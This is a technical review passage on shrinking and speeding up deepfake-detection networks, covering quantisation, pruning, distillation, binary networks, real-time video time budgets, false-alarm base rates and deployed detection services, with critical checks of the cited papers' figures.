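For a single crop, ResNet-50 needs more than five times as much total memory as MobileNetV2. For a batch of 32, it needs only 1.6 times as much. Choosing a smaller backbone therefore saves a large share of the memory on a phone that checks one face at a time, but a much smaller share on a server that processes large batches.

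The runtime's memory use is harder to predict. A common method of computing a convolution first copies the patch under every filter position into a large matrix. For a 3×3 convolution in ResNet-50's first stage, this matrix takes 7.2 megabytes, which raises the peak from about 7 megabytes to 12. On a graphics card, the supporting libraries can occupy several hundred megabytes, more than any of the standard backbones. The face detector also takes up memory unless the program unloads it before the classifier runs.

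### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each number as a small integer. With k bits there are 2^k possible integers, and two constants link them to the original values: the step size s and the zero point z, which is the integer that stands for 0. In the form that Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DefakeQ*, give for a number x:

q = clamp(round(x/s) + z, 0, 2^k − 1)

x̂ = s · (q − z)

The clamp replaces anything outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed integer, and the network uses x̂ in place of x.

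Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.6 and 0.9 and are stored as 4-bit integers. There are 16 integers, so the step between neighboring values is s = 1.5/15 = 0.1, and the integer that represents zero is z = 6. A weight of 0.34 becomes round(3.4) + 6 = 9, which represents 0.1 × (9 − 6) = 0.3, an error of 0.04. The largest possible error for weights in this range is half a step, or 0.05. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.006 and the largest error about 0.003.

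One extreme weight can make this rounding less accurate. If the largest weight were 9.0 instead of 0.9, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.64, and weights of 0.30 and 0.34 would round to 0 and 0.64. Li and colleagues therefore give each channel of weights its own step size.

Ignoring these constants, the weights of four backbones would take up the following space, in megabytes:

| Backbone | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
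|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 102 | 51 | 26 | 13 | 6.4 |
| Xception | 92 | 46 | 23 | 11 | 5.7 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 77 | 39 | 19 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 14 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Quantising the weights shrinks the model file. Quantising the activations too reduces memory use further and lets the chip do integer arithmetic. Many chips support 8-bit arithmetic, but few can do 2- or 3-bit arithmetic quickly.

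Post-training quantisation rounds the numbers in a trained network. It needs only a small set of sample images to find the range of each layer's activations. The alternative is to simulate quantisation during training, so that the network learns to work with rounded numbers. The program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight but uses the rounded version to compute predictions. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the weights from changing, so the program ignores the rounding when it calculates how to adjust them. In the 4-bit example, ten adjustments of 0.002 would move the stored weight from 0.34 to 0.36, and the network would then use 0.4 instead of 0.3. Training with simulated quantisation usually gives better accuracy at low precision, but it requires the training data and much more computation.

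### How rounding can erase the traces of a fake

Rounding can destroy the faint repeating pattern that some generators leave. In a picture whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the step with 4 bits is 255/15 = 17:

```
original pixels        10  14  10  14  10  14
after 4-bit rounding   17  17  17  17  17  17
```

The pattern is lost, but it would survive at 8 bits, where the step is 1. Activations deeper in the network can lose patterns in the same way.

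Rounding can also exaggerate a difference. If the pixels alternated between 7 and 11, they would become 0 and 17, because the boundary between the two levels is 8.5. Tao and colleagues saw this problem in 4-bit versions of whole pictures, where rounding changed the balance of light and shadow. They warn that a detector could mistake such changes for signs of a generated image.

They reduced the problem by giving the network the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values. In the example, these differences are only +4 and −4. If all differences in a picture lay between −15 and 15, a 4-bit step would be 2 instead of 17, and the pattern would survive. Tao and colleagues measured the rounding error in each layer and found larger errors with colour images than with pixel differences, particularly in the early layers.

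### Pruning

Pruning removes weights that contribute little, usually those closest to zero. Removing individual weights shrinks the file by less than the percentage removed. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights, and setting 80% of them to zero leaves 2.34 million. An ordinary model file stores each zero in four bytes, so it stays at 47 megabytes. A format that stores only the remaining weights, each with a four-byte position, takes 19 megabytes, or 40% of the original size. The network also runs no faster unless its software can skip the zeros.

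Removing whole filters avoids these problems. A layer with 3×3 filters and 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights. Removing half the filters from this layer and the one before it leaves 32 channels in and out, and 9,216 weights. The result is an ordinary, smaller layer that needs a quarter of the arithmetic. But removing a filter also discards its useful weights, so accuracy tends to fall sooner.

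Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Features for Deepfake Detection through the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, removed individual weights from four detectors. They built on *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which found that large networks contain small subnetworks that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on their own. Over eight rounds, they trained each detector, removed the 20% of weights nearest zero and trained it again. On about 11,000 test images derived from the OpenForensics dataset, the accuracies were (in %):

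| Network | Before pruning | With 80% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Xception | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Five-layer CNN | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| MesoNet | 62.6 | 56.2 |

The larger networks lost almost no accuracy when pruned. Al Amin and colleagues describe MesoNet as keeping about 90% of its accuracy, but guessing would score about 50% on a balanced test, so MesoNet lost half of its advantage over guessing. Their version had only 15,000 parameters before pruning and 3,000 after.

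They also warn that pruning by size tends to keep weights that respond to common features and remove those that respond to rare ones. Detecting a trace that appears in only a few training images may depend on small weights, and losing that ability would barely change average accuracy. They did not measure accuracy separately for rare kinds of fake, so their results don't show how serious this risk is.

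### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the true labels and from the teacher's probabilities, which also show how clear each case is. The usual method softens these probabilities by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" T. If the raw scores are 4 for fake and 0 for real, the probability of fake is 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. For a borderline image with scores of 1 and 0, the probabilities are 73% and 62%, respectively.

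Karathanasis, Violos and Kompatsiaris (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Compression and Transfer Learning Techniques in DeepFake Detection*, used T = 2 and a loss with two parts:

loss = w · T² · (distance from the teacher's softened probabilities) + (1 − w) · (error on the true label)

The weight w sets how much the student trusts the teacher. They recommend lowering it when the teacher performs badly on the new data.

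Distillation works with any pair of architectures, and developers can quantise the student afterwards. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026), a survey of AI on local devices, reports that a ShuffleNetV2 distilled from four CNN teachers recognised leaf diseases with 98.5% accuracy. Quantising it to 8 bits lowered this to 97.5%.

### Compressed detectors on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

Karathanasis and colleagues compared pruning, distillation and quantisation on the same detector, a VGG-style network with 4.5 million parameters. On a dataset of 140,000 real and generated faces, pruning without further training reduced accuracy from 99.0% to 95.9% with 40% of the weights left, 84.9% with 20% and 55.3% with 10%. A distilled student with 10% of the parameters reached 97.7%. The student also had a different architecture, with five depthwise separable convolutions in place of the teacher's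 eight ordinary ones.

Retraining brings the pruned network's accuracy back to nearly that of the full network. On a dataset of images from nine generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, the full detector was 92.7% accurate. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was 91.7% after pruning and retraining, and 91.9% after distillation.

These tests used generators that the detector had already seen. In another experiment, Karathanasis and colleagues trained on images from ProGAN and then tested on faces from ProGAN and from other sources. The accuracies were (in %):

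| Test faces | Full detector | Pruned to 10% | Distilled to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (familiar) | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| StarGAN | 80.4 | 85.1 | 93.0 |
| WhichFaceIsReal | 57.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 |
| DeepFake | 49.2 | 49.6 | 56.4 |

The full and compressed detectors all failed on unfamiliar fakes, so compression was not the cause. The full network did no better than guessing on the DeepFake set. Both compressed networks did slightly better than the full one on every set, perhaps because they had less capacity to memorise details of ProGAN's images. The ProGAN set has only 400 images, so the two-point difference there between the full and distilled networks is eight images.

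*A Brief Review for Compression and Transfer Learning Techniques in DeepFake Detection*, a companion paper by Karathanasis, Violos and colleagues (2025), reports that pruning did better than distillation on fakes from unfamiliar generators at every compression level except the highest, where only 10% of the parameters remained.

Their quantisation test is weak evidence of how far the standard backbones can be compressed. They used a PyTorch method that converts only fully connected layers, and it shrank the file from 18.4 to 13.4 megabytes while accuracy fell by 0.02 points. Processing time on a CPU fell by 16% on one dataset and rose by 3% on another. A ResNet-50 detector would gain almost nothing from this method, because its only fully connected layer has about 4,000 of its more than 23 million weights. Other quantisation methods do convert convolutional layers.

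### From binary networks to 2 bits

The most extreme form of quantisation stores each weight and activation in one bit, as either +1 or −1. Multiplying two such numbers only requires checking whether they match. If m of n pairs match, the sum of the products is 2m − n, and a processor can compare dozens of pairs in one operation. In theory, one-bit quantisation makes a network 58 times faster and 32 times smaller.

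In *Faster Than Lies*, Lanzino, Fontana and colleagues (2024) built what they describe as the first deepfake detector based on a binary network. They used BNext, a mostly binary network pretrained on ImageNet, and added two channels to the colour image, one for its frequencies and one for local texture. On DFFD, a dataset of manipulated and generated faces, the smallest version reached an AUC of 0.9994, compared with 0.9964 for Xception. By their count, it uses 0.89 billion operations, compared with 18 billion for Xception.

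These savings are theoretical. Lanzino and colleagues did not time the detector on a phone, and they acknowledge that it needs special software or hardware to benefit from the lower precision. The detector is also larger than a fully binary network would be, because BNext keeps some of its parts at higher precision. Its 29.8 million parameters would fit into 3.7 megabytes at one bit each, but Tao and colleagues list its size as 13.3 megabytes.

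Tao and colleagues aimed for 2 or 3 bits instead. They first quantised an ordinary ResNet-23 to 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits. On images from ProGAN, the familiar generator, accuracy never fell below 99.4%. On unfamiliar generators, it ranged from about 71% to 80%, compared with 77.6% at full precision. In a test on familiar images alone, even 1-bit quantisation would therefore have appeared to lose almost no accuracy.

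Besides feeding in pixel differences, they made two changes to the network. The first adds a full-precision shortcut around each quantised convolution to carry fine texture that rounding would remove. The shortcut only averages or copies values, so it needs little computation, and training sets how much it contributes.

The second change is to space the levels unevenly. Most activations lie close to zero, so evenly spaced levels waste many integers on rare large values. Tao and colleagues shift the activations and take their logarithm before rounding, which puts more levels where most of the values are. The program can build this step into a lookup table, so it adds no computation when the detector runs.

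With 2 bits, a plain quantised ResNet-23 averaged 74.8% accuracy on eight test sources. Adding pixel differences raised this by 7.4 points, the shortcuts by another 7.5 and the new spacing by another 2.1. The following table compares the result with other low-bit detectors (accuracy in %). The first average covers seven GANs and one set of face swaps, which also has its own column. The second covers eight sets, mostly from diffusion models, the type of generator behind most current image tools.

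| Method | Bits | GANs and face swaps | Diffusion models | Face swaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax | 4 | 64.9 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| LSQ | 4 | 77.3 | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| N2UQ | 3 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| Tao and colleagues | 3 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 67.0 |
| Tao and colleagues | 2 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 76.9 |
| Lanzino and colleagues | 1 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 54.0 |

Tao and colleagues' detector is by far the best on average, but not on face swaps, where the older LSQ method scores eight points higher than the detector's 2-bit version. Face-swap videos may contain fewer of the enlargement traces that pixel differences reveal. For detecting manipulated faces, the last column matters more than the averages.

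Lanzino and colleagues' binary network may have scored poorly because of how Tao and colleagues trained it. It reached only 73.2% on ProGAN, the familiar generator, while Tao and colleagues' own 1-bit ResNet-23 scored above 99%, so one bit was evidently enough for that task.

Tao and colleagues report that the 2-bit detector takes 5.0 megabytes, compared with 62 for the full-precision ResNet-23, a 12.4-fold saving. It needs 0.25 billion operations instead of 2.7 billion, a 10.8-fold saving, but this count is theoretical and they give no running times. Their comparison with other detectors mixes units, listing ResNet-50 at 25.6 megabytes when it has 25.6 million parameters and takes about 102 megabytes.

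Smaller networks again lost more accuracy. Plain quantisation left MobileNetV2 with an average accuracy of 54.6%, compared with about 75% for both ResNet-23 and ResNet-50. The improved method raised MobileNetV2 to 80.2% and ResNet-50 to 94.0%. At 2 bits, ResNet-50's weights would take about 6 megabytes, less than half the size of a full-precision MobileNetV2. If file size is the main limit, heavily quantising a large backbone may therefore be better than starting with a small one. It helps less with speed on chips without 2-bit arithmetic.

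### DeFakeQ

DeFakeQ, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, quantises an existing detector without retraining it on the full dataset. It needs 256 images from FaceForensics++ to adjust the quantised network. Accuracy fell slightly with 512 or 1,024 images.

The method gives more bits to the layers that matter most. It scores each layer by multiplying the size of every weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it, then averaging the results. A large weight on a channel that is nearly always zero therefore counts for little. The program then chooses the number of bits b for each layer so as to minimise the sum of

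importance × 2^(−b)

while keeping the average number of bits below a limit. The factor 2^(−b) reflects the fact that each extra bit roughly halves the rounding error. Suppose two layers of equal size have importance 8 and 1, and the average may not exceed 6 bits:

```
                               important layer   other layer     sum
8 bits and 4 bits                  8 / 256     +   1 / 16    =  0.094
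6 bits each                        8 / 64      +   1 / 64    =  0.141
4 bits and 8 bits                  8 / 16      +   1 / 256   =  0.504
```

The first choice is best, although it leaves the less important layer with only 4 bits.

A second step is meant to preserve useful features inside each layer. During the adjustment, the program temporarily restores a random selection of channels to full precision. It then trains the quantised network to produce features close to those of the original detector for the same image, and unlike those for other images. Each step helped alone, but the two together helped much more. For one transformer, ViT-Base, the score on Celeb-DF's first version was 58.9 with basic quantisation, 63.3 with only the first step added, 61.9 with only the second and 76.4 with both. Li and colleagues call these scores accuracy but define them as AUC, here multiplied by 100.

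The result most relevant to CNNs is for UCF, a detector built on Xception. DeFakeQ shrank it from 91.6 to 9.1 megabytes. Li and colleagues had trained it on FaceForensics++ and tested it on other datasets:

| Test set | Full precision | DeFakeQ | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF, version 1 | 77.9 | 70.7 | 51.7 |
| Celeb-DF, version 2 | 75.3 | 69.3 | 47.9 |
| DFDC | 74.0 | 67.3 | 55.5 |
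| DFDC preview | 78.5 | 70.2 | 58.9 |

An AUC of 50 is chance, so the detector's advantage over chance fell from 27.9 points to 20.7 on the first dataset, and by roughly a quarter on all four. This is a substantial loss for a detector that was already unreliable on unfamiliar fakes. Li and colleagues say the detector kept about 90% of its original performance, but that figure compares the raw AUCs without subtracting chance.

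At 9.1 megabytes, the compressed UCF file has an average of about 3.2 bits for each of the model's 22.9 million parameters. Li and colleagues give 8 and 4 bits as examples of the widths that DeFakeQ assigns, but many of UCF's layers must have fewer than 4.

DeFakeQ's lead over other methods is less convincing than it looks, because those methods did implausibly badly. BRECQ compressed UCF to 22.9 megabytes, or 8 bits per parameter, and the compressed model's AUC was 45.3 on the first version of Celeb-DF and 39.7 on DFDC, both worse than chance. Rounding to 8 bits normally causes only small errors, and Tao and colleagues' 8-bit ResNet had no such drop in accuracy. Methods other than quantisation also failed. A distillation method shrank the transformer Swin-Base by only 31%, yet its score on one dataset fell from 86.5 to 49.0. These results suggest that the other methods were badly adapted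 to the task or set up wrongly. DeFakeQ's scores may still be sound, but its lead over a well-tuned 8-bit or 4-bit detector is probably much smaller.

Seven of the eleven networks in the study are standard transformers, in small and large versions. The standard backbones don't include MobileNet, EfficientNet or a plain ResNet-50, so the study can't show whether DeFakeQ would preserve the accuracy of a network that is already small.

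Li and colleagues also base their case for compression on doubtful figures for Xception. They list an Xception-based detector as having 28 million parameters, 1.2 billion FLOPs and a latency of 350 milliseconds on an unnamed high-end phone chip. Chollet's original Xception paper gives 22.9 million parameters, which at four bytes each matches the 91.6 megabytes that Li and colleagues list for UCF. Xception also needs 8.4 billion multiply-adds at its native input size, seven times their figure. To need only 1.2 billion, it would have to take images about 113 pixels wide.

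Li and colleagues also installed DeFakeQ on Android phones and ran it on fakes from five face-manipulation methods. They give three latencies: an average of 25 milliseconds per frame, around 35 milliseconds, and at most 50 milliseconds per image. These may come from different measurements, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't name the phone or identify which of the eleven detectors ran on it. We can't tell how much faster quantisation made the detector, because there is no timing for a full-precision version on the same phone.

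The reported power consumption is 87 milliwatts. At 25 milliseconds per frame, that is about 2 millijoules per image. A busy phone processor typically draws watts rather than milliwatts, so the figure may cover only part of the chip or include idle time. The test shows that a compressed detector can run on a phone without a server, but its speed and energy use still need to be measured on a named device.

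## Can they run in real time on live video?

On a computer with a good graphics card, a CNN detector can analyze a video call in real time, especially if a delay of a few seconds before a warning is acceptable. Most of the standard backbones need 4 to 15 milliseconds per face on a server card, and a call typically shows a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Finding the face can take longer than classifying it, so a faster backbone may barely change the total time. False alarms and the compression used in calls are harder problems than speed.

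### Three meanings of "real time"

Real time in the strictest sense means that the detector scores every frame of a call. At 30 frames per second, it has 1000/30, or about 33, milliseconds per frame. The program can decode one frame while it classifies the previous one, so it keeps up as long as its slowest step takes less than 33 milliseconds, although each result takes longer than that to arrive.

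For fraud prevention, a warning within a few seconds is usually enough. Fraunhofer's *a real time warning system for fake videoconferences* (2026) describes a finance chief in Singapore who transferred about $500,000 after a 2025 Zoom call in which the other participants, including his boss, were AI-generated. A detector that checked a few frames per second could have warned him long before the transfer.

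A platform that checks uploaded videos needs only throughput. The winner of the DeeperForensics contest took about 2.6 seconds per ten-second clip on a server with one V100 card. That server could check about 34,000 clips a day, so a platform that receives a million such clips a day would need about 30 servers.

### A time budget for one frame

Before the classifier can score a face, the program has to decode the compressed video into pixels, find the face and cut it out. Most compressed frames store only changes from other frames, so the program usually has to decode even the frames it will not check. Some graphics cards have dedicated circuits for decoding. NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), a detector for fully generated video, requires circuits for both decoding and encoding, which rules out some powerful server cards such as the A100.

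A face detector then searches the whole frame. Once the detector finds a face, a tracker can follow it by searching only near its last position, which is usually much faster. After cropping and classifying the face, the program averages the new score with earlier ones, which takes almost no time.

In *Comparative Study of MTCNN and YuNet for Deepfake Detection*, Adithya, Tanush and colleagues (2025) timed two face detectors on the same hardware. MTCNN, which passes possible faces through three small networks in turn, took 24 milliseconds per image. YuNet, a tiny network designed for small devices, took 8 milliseconds. With either one, their complete deepfake detector was only slightly better than guessing, at 52% and 57% accuracy, so the study is more useful for its timings than its accuracy results.

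The following budget combines the MTCNN time with Keras's A100 time for Xception. The times for decoding and cropping are assumptions, and the others come from different machines, so the budget illustrates how the time divides among the steps rather than how fast a real system would run.

| Step | Time (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 5 | Assumption |
| Face detection with MTCNN | 24 | Adithya and colleagues |
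| Cropping and resizing | 1 | Assumption |
| Classification with Xception | 8.1 | Keras, A100 |
| Averaging | under 0.1 | Assumption |
| Total | 38.1 | |

If the steps run one after another, this program is too slow for 30 frames per second. Replacing Xception with MobileNetV2 cuts classification from 8.1 to 3.8 milliseconds, but the other steps take 30 milliseconds, so the total of 33.8 is still slightly too slow. Replacing MTCNN with YuNet brings the total down to 22.1 milliseconds.

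The backbone matters more when several people are visible, because the face detector runs once per frame while the classifier runs once per face. A frame with four faces takes 65 milliseconds with Xception and 48 with MobileNetV2, which is 26% less, compared with 11% less for a single face. Classifying the four crops as one batch would narrow the gap.

### What sampling and tracking save

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so checking all of them adds little information. The next table applies the same budget to one second of video with one face, so a program that needs more than 1,000 milliseconds falls behind. The tracker's time of 2 milliseconds per frame is another assumption.

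| Frames checked | Finding the face | Backbone | Work per second of video (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | MTCNN on every frame | Xception | 1,143 |
| All 30 | MTCNN on every frame | MobileNetV2 | 1,014 |
| All 30 | YuNet on every frame | Xception | 663 |
| All 30 | MTCNN on every tenth frame, tracker on the rest | Xception | 549 |
| 3 | MTCNN on the checked frames | Xception | 249 |
| 3 | MTCNN on the checked frames | MobileNetV2 | 236 |

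Tracking halves the work, and sampling cuts it by almost 80%. With sampling, the choice between Xception and MobileNetV2 changes the total by only 5%. Decoding then takes 150 of the 249 milliseconds, but a detector can skip this step by reading frames the call software has already decoded.

Tracking lowers the average time per frame but not the longest. Every tenth frame still takes 38 milliseconds, so a program that marks faces on screen would stutter unless it ran the face detector in parallel. Trackers can also drift off a face or miss a new one, so the detector has to run again at intervals.

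*Evaluating Features and Variations in Deepfake Videos Using the CoAtNet Model* (2025) compares five ways to choose frames. One takes the middle frame and another takes 15 random frames. The other three choose frames by the motion between them, their similarity, or the positions of facial landmarks. Some of these methods suit only recordings, because a detector can't identify the middle frame of a call until the call ends. A live detector can take frames at regular intervals instead.

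Sampling and averaging delay the warning. Suppose the detector checks three frames per second and averages the last 15 scores, or five seconds of video. If someone switches on a face swap during the call and the scores jump from 0.2 to 0.9, the average after *k* fake frames is 0.2 + 0.7*k*/15. It passes a threshold of 0.5 at the seventh frame, 2.3 seconds after the swap began. An average over three scores would pass it after two frames, or 0.7 seconds, but two wrong scores on a real face could trigger a false alarm.

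### Detectors designed for live video

Networks like Xception can be practical for live video on a computer with a server-class graphics card. They are less likely to be practical on phones and ordinary laptops, for which several research groups have designed smaller networks. *Unmasking digital deceptions*, a 2025 review, however, calls real-time detection an open problem and considers networks like Xception impractical for video streams without frame sampling or special hardware, which is too pessimistic for server-class machines.

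*A Spatial-Frequency Aware Multi-Scale Fusion Network for Real-Time Deepfake Detection* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SFMFNet, a network built for uses such as video conferencing. It has 6.64 million parameters and needs 1.27 billion operations for a 256×256 crop. A small CNN produces feature maps at three scales, and a wavelet transform splits each map into local averages and local differences, so fine repeating patterns appear in their own channel. The network uses these channels to strengthen the parts of the map that look suspicious.

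SFMFNet also uses attention to relate fine features to coarse ones. Attention compares every position with every other, so a 32×32 map would need about a million comparisons. SFMFNet first averages the map down to a small grid. An 8×8 grid, for example, would need only 4,096 comparisons.

Lv and colleagues trained SFMFNet on FaceForensics++ and tested it there and on five other datasets. The last column averages the AUCs on those five:

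| Detector | Operations (billions) | Parameters (millions) | AUC, FaceForensics++ | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFMFNet | 1.27 | 6.6 | 0.987 | 0.844 |
| AlexNet | 1.32 | 61.1 | 0.942 | 0.760 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.37 | 11.7 | 0.981 | 0.764 |
| Xception | 5.98 | 20.8 | 0.964 | 0.787 |
| UCF | 10.53 | 47.6 | 0.971 | 0.798 |

SFMFNet is the smallest and most accurate of these detectors, though it beat Xception by 12 points on the preview version of DFDC and by only two on the full version. Lv and colleagues reported its operation and parameter counts but not its running time. It needs about half as many operations as ResNet-18, but its wavelets and attention add many small steps, which have made other networks slower than expected from their operation counts. SFMFNet may therefore be no faster than ResNet-18 on a graphics card.

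*FreqMamba* (2026) does include timings. Its detector, which also combines the image with its frequencies, processes 172 frames per second on a mid-range graphics card. It needs 14.7 times fewer operations than Xception but is only 2.5 times as fast. When trained on other data and tested on Celeb-DF, it had an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.737 for Xception.

The FreqMamba and SFMFNet papers give the same AUC for Xception on Celeb-DF, 0.7365. Two training runs would rarely agree to four digits, so at least one paper probably took the number from an earlier benchmark. In that case, part of its detector's lead over Xception could come from better training.

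### MoDA and its light version

*Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of what a smaller network loses. Its detector, MoDA, looks for videos in which a generator has animated a portrait with someone else's movements, including whole-body movements, so the results may not carry over to face swaps. However, MoDA uses a familiar backbone, Xception. One Xception network receives the colour image and another receives a filtered version that keeps mainly fine detail. Further modules align the two sets of features, focus on suspicious regions and combine features from several scales.

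Liu and colleagues made a light version intended for phones by keeping only the first three stages of each Xception network and leaving out the extra modules. They ran all their experiments on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

| Version | AUC | False-positive rate | Memory | Time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.969 | 0.023 | 1.6 GB | 7.6 |
| Light | 0.756 | 0.067 | 164 MB | 2.0 |

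The light version needs a tenth of the memory and about a quarter of the time, but it loses almost half of the full version's advantage over chance. The extra modules seem to account for most of the accuracy, so the shortened backbones may not be the cause of this loss. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues added the features of the two networks together without the modules and got the same AUC as the light version, 0.756. The attention module alone takes 44% of the full version's running time.

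Liu and colleagues describe the full version's time of 0.183 seconds for 24 frames as "end-to-end", but the times they list for its four modules already add up to that total, so it includes no time for decoding the video. The light version took 2.0 milliseconds on a workstation card, which doesn't show how fast it would run on a phone. The phone test of DeFakeQ is closer to the intended use, but its average of 25 milliseconds per frame would leave only 8 milliseconds for all the other steps.

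### Why most alerts can be wrong

MoDA's light version has a false-positive rate of 6.7%, so most of its alerts would be wrong if fakes were rare. If one in 1,000 uploaded videos were fake, it would flag about 67 of the 999 real ones. Even if it also caught the fake, only about one in 68 alerts, or 1.5%, would be right.

In general, if a share *p* of the videos is fake, and the detector catches a share *r* of the fakes and flags a share *f* of the real videos, the share of alerts that are right is

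*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Liu and colleagues don't report what share of fakes the light version catches, but its AUC of 0.756 implies a share of at most 0.756 / 0.933, or about 0.81, at a false-positive rate of 0.067, provided the AUC and that rate come from the same scores. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false-positive rate. If the detector catches a share *r* at a rate of 0.067, it catches at least that share at every higher rate, so the area is at least *r* × (1 − 0.067).

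| Detector and test | Real videos flagged | Fakes caught | Alerts that are right, 1 in 1,000 fake | Alerts that are right, 1 in 10 fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light version, familiar generators | 6.7% | at most 81% | at most 1.2% | at most 57% |
| Full version, familiar generators | 2.3% | 98.4% | 4.1% | 83% |
| Full version, unfamiliar generators | 4.1% | 91.4% | 2.2% | 71% |

The share of fakes among the videos checked affects how useful the alerts are more than the choice between the two versions does. A phone app that checks only clips its user already suspects may encounter many fakes, so its alerts can be useful. If the same detector ran on every upload, most of the videos it flagged would be real. With one fake in every 1,000 videos, the full version would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be right, and its measured rate is 23 times that.

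Liu and colleagues similarly recommend using MoDA to select or rank videos for review, not to remove them automatically, and setting the threshold according to the expected share of fakes. Such a threshold works only if the scores are well calibrated on new videos.

False alarms add up on live calls because the detector makes a new decision every few seconds. An hour has 720 five-second windows, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise about seven false alarms per hour for each real participant. These would probably come in clusters, for example while someone sits in bad light. Requiring several suspicious windows in a row would remove many false alarms but delay the warning.

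### Using a small network to screen for a large one

A two-stage system runs a fast network on everything and a slower, more accurate one only on what the first network flags. The average time is

time of the small network + share flagged × time of the large network

With MoDA's two versions, this gives the following times per frame:

```
full version on everything                      7.6 ms
light version first, 7% flagged     2.0 + 0.07 × 7.6  =  2.5 ms
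light version first, 30% flagged    2.0 + 0.30 × 7.6  =  4.3 ms
```

Screening saves time as long as the light version flags fewer than 74% of the videos. It also suits phones, because the device sends only flagged clips to a server. Liu and colleagues propose running the light version on the device and the full version on the platform's servers.

However, a fake that the first network misses never reaches the second. At its reported false-positive rate, the light version misses at least 19% of fakes, while the full version alone misses less than 2%. A lower threshold in the first stage would catch more fakes but flag more real videos, so the example with 30% flagged may be the more realistic one.

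The second stage also removes false alarms, and it removes more of them when the two networks make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 videos are fake. The light version flags about 6,700 real videos and at most 81 fakes. If the full version's errors are unrelated to the light version's, it wrongly confirms 2.3% of those real videos, or about 150, and a third of the final alerts are right. If the light version flags every real video that the full version gets wrong, about 2,300 false alarms remain, and only 3% of the final alerts are right. Both versions use the same inputs and the same type of backbone, so their errors probably overlap considerably. A second network with a different design might remove more false alarms.

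### What video-call compression removes

Martin Steinebach, head of the media security department at the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, says that compression in video calls destroys image traces that earlier detectors often relied on. Fraunhofer provides no measurements with his statement. Studies of compressed video files support it, although none of those described here tested actual call traffic.

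Video compression stores each small block of pixels as a set of patterns, from smooth to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern. For example, the pixel row 10, 14, 10, 14 is an average of 12 plus an alternating pattern of strength 2. Rounding to whole numbers preserves the alternating pattern, but rounding to multiples of 10 reduces its strength to 0 and leaves a flat row of about 12. Call software typically rounds more coarsely when the connection slows down, so a fake face can lose its traces of manipulation in the middle of a call.

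In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), Xception's AUC on FaceForensics++ videos fell by 12.8 points when the researchers moved from light to heavy compression with H.264, a common video format. F3-Net and FreqNet, two detectors that analyse frequencies, lost 13.2 and 21.9 points. The researchers advise training on the compression levels expected in use. They compressed each video only once, but a fake in a video call may be compressed several times.

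*Celeb-DF++* reports smaller losses across a range of detectors. At its stronger compression level, the average score fell by 4.4% for single frames and 7.5% for whole videos, so combining frames did not protect the detectors. Some detectors already scored too low to fall much further, such as MesoNet, whose average AUC in this benchmark was 47.9, where 50 is chance.

Compression also lowers the accuracy of detectors designed to withstand it. NVIDIA says its synthetic-video detector reaches up to 92% accuracy on uncompressed video, 87% at "15% compression" and 82% at 50%, but doesn't explain what the compression percentages measure. The detector consists of two transformers with 172 million parameters in total, far more than any of the standard CNN backbones.

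Calls can also include background blur, changing light and movement behind the speaker, which Fraunhofer lists as possible causes of false alarms on real people. Its researchers therefore add such disturbances to their training data.

### Systems in use

The MeVer service does a lot of processing besides running the backbone. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2022) describes a website for trusted partners such as fact-checkers. A user submits a link, and the service downloads the video and splits it into shots. It runs MTCNN on at most 64 frames per shot and groups the faces by person. It drops groups that appear in less than a fifth of the shot's frames, because they are probably detection errors.

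Five networks then score each remaining face. Four build on EfficientNet-B4 and one is an EfficientNetV2. One person in one shot can therefore require 64 × 5 = 320 network runs. If each run took as long as an EfficientNet-B4 on an A100, all 320 would take about five seconds. Downloading was much slower at first, taking about three and a half minutes for a ten-megabyte video at 50 kilobytes per second. Different download software raised the speed to about 700 kilobytes per second, which cuts the wait to 14 seconds and saves more time than any change of backbone could have.

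MeVer averages the scores for each person in a shot, but then uses the highest score in the whole video, so a long stretch of real footage can't lower the score of a short fake scene. But every extra shot is another chance for a false alarm. If the service wrongly flagged 2% of real shots, independently of one another, it would flag about a third of real videos with 20 shots.

On Celeb-DF, which none of the five networks had trained on, MeVer's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real videos and on fakes) was 82.8%. DeepWare, a public scanner built on EfficientNet-B7, scored 77.5%. DeepWare also has an Android app, which probably sends videos to a server instead of checking them on the phone, because EfficientNet-B7 needs so much computation.

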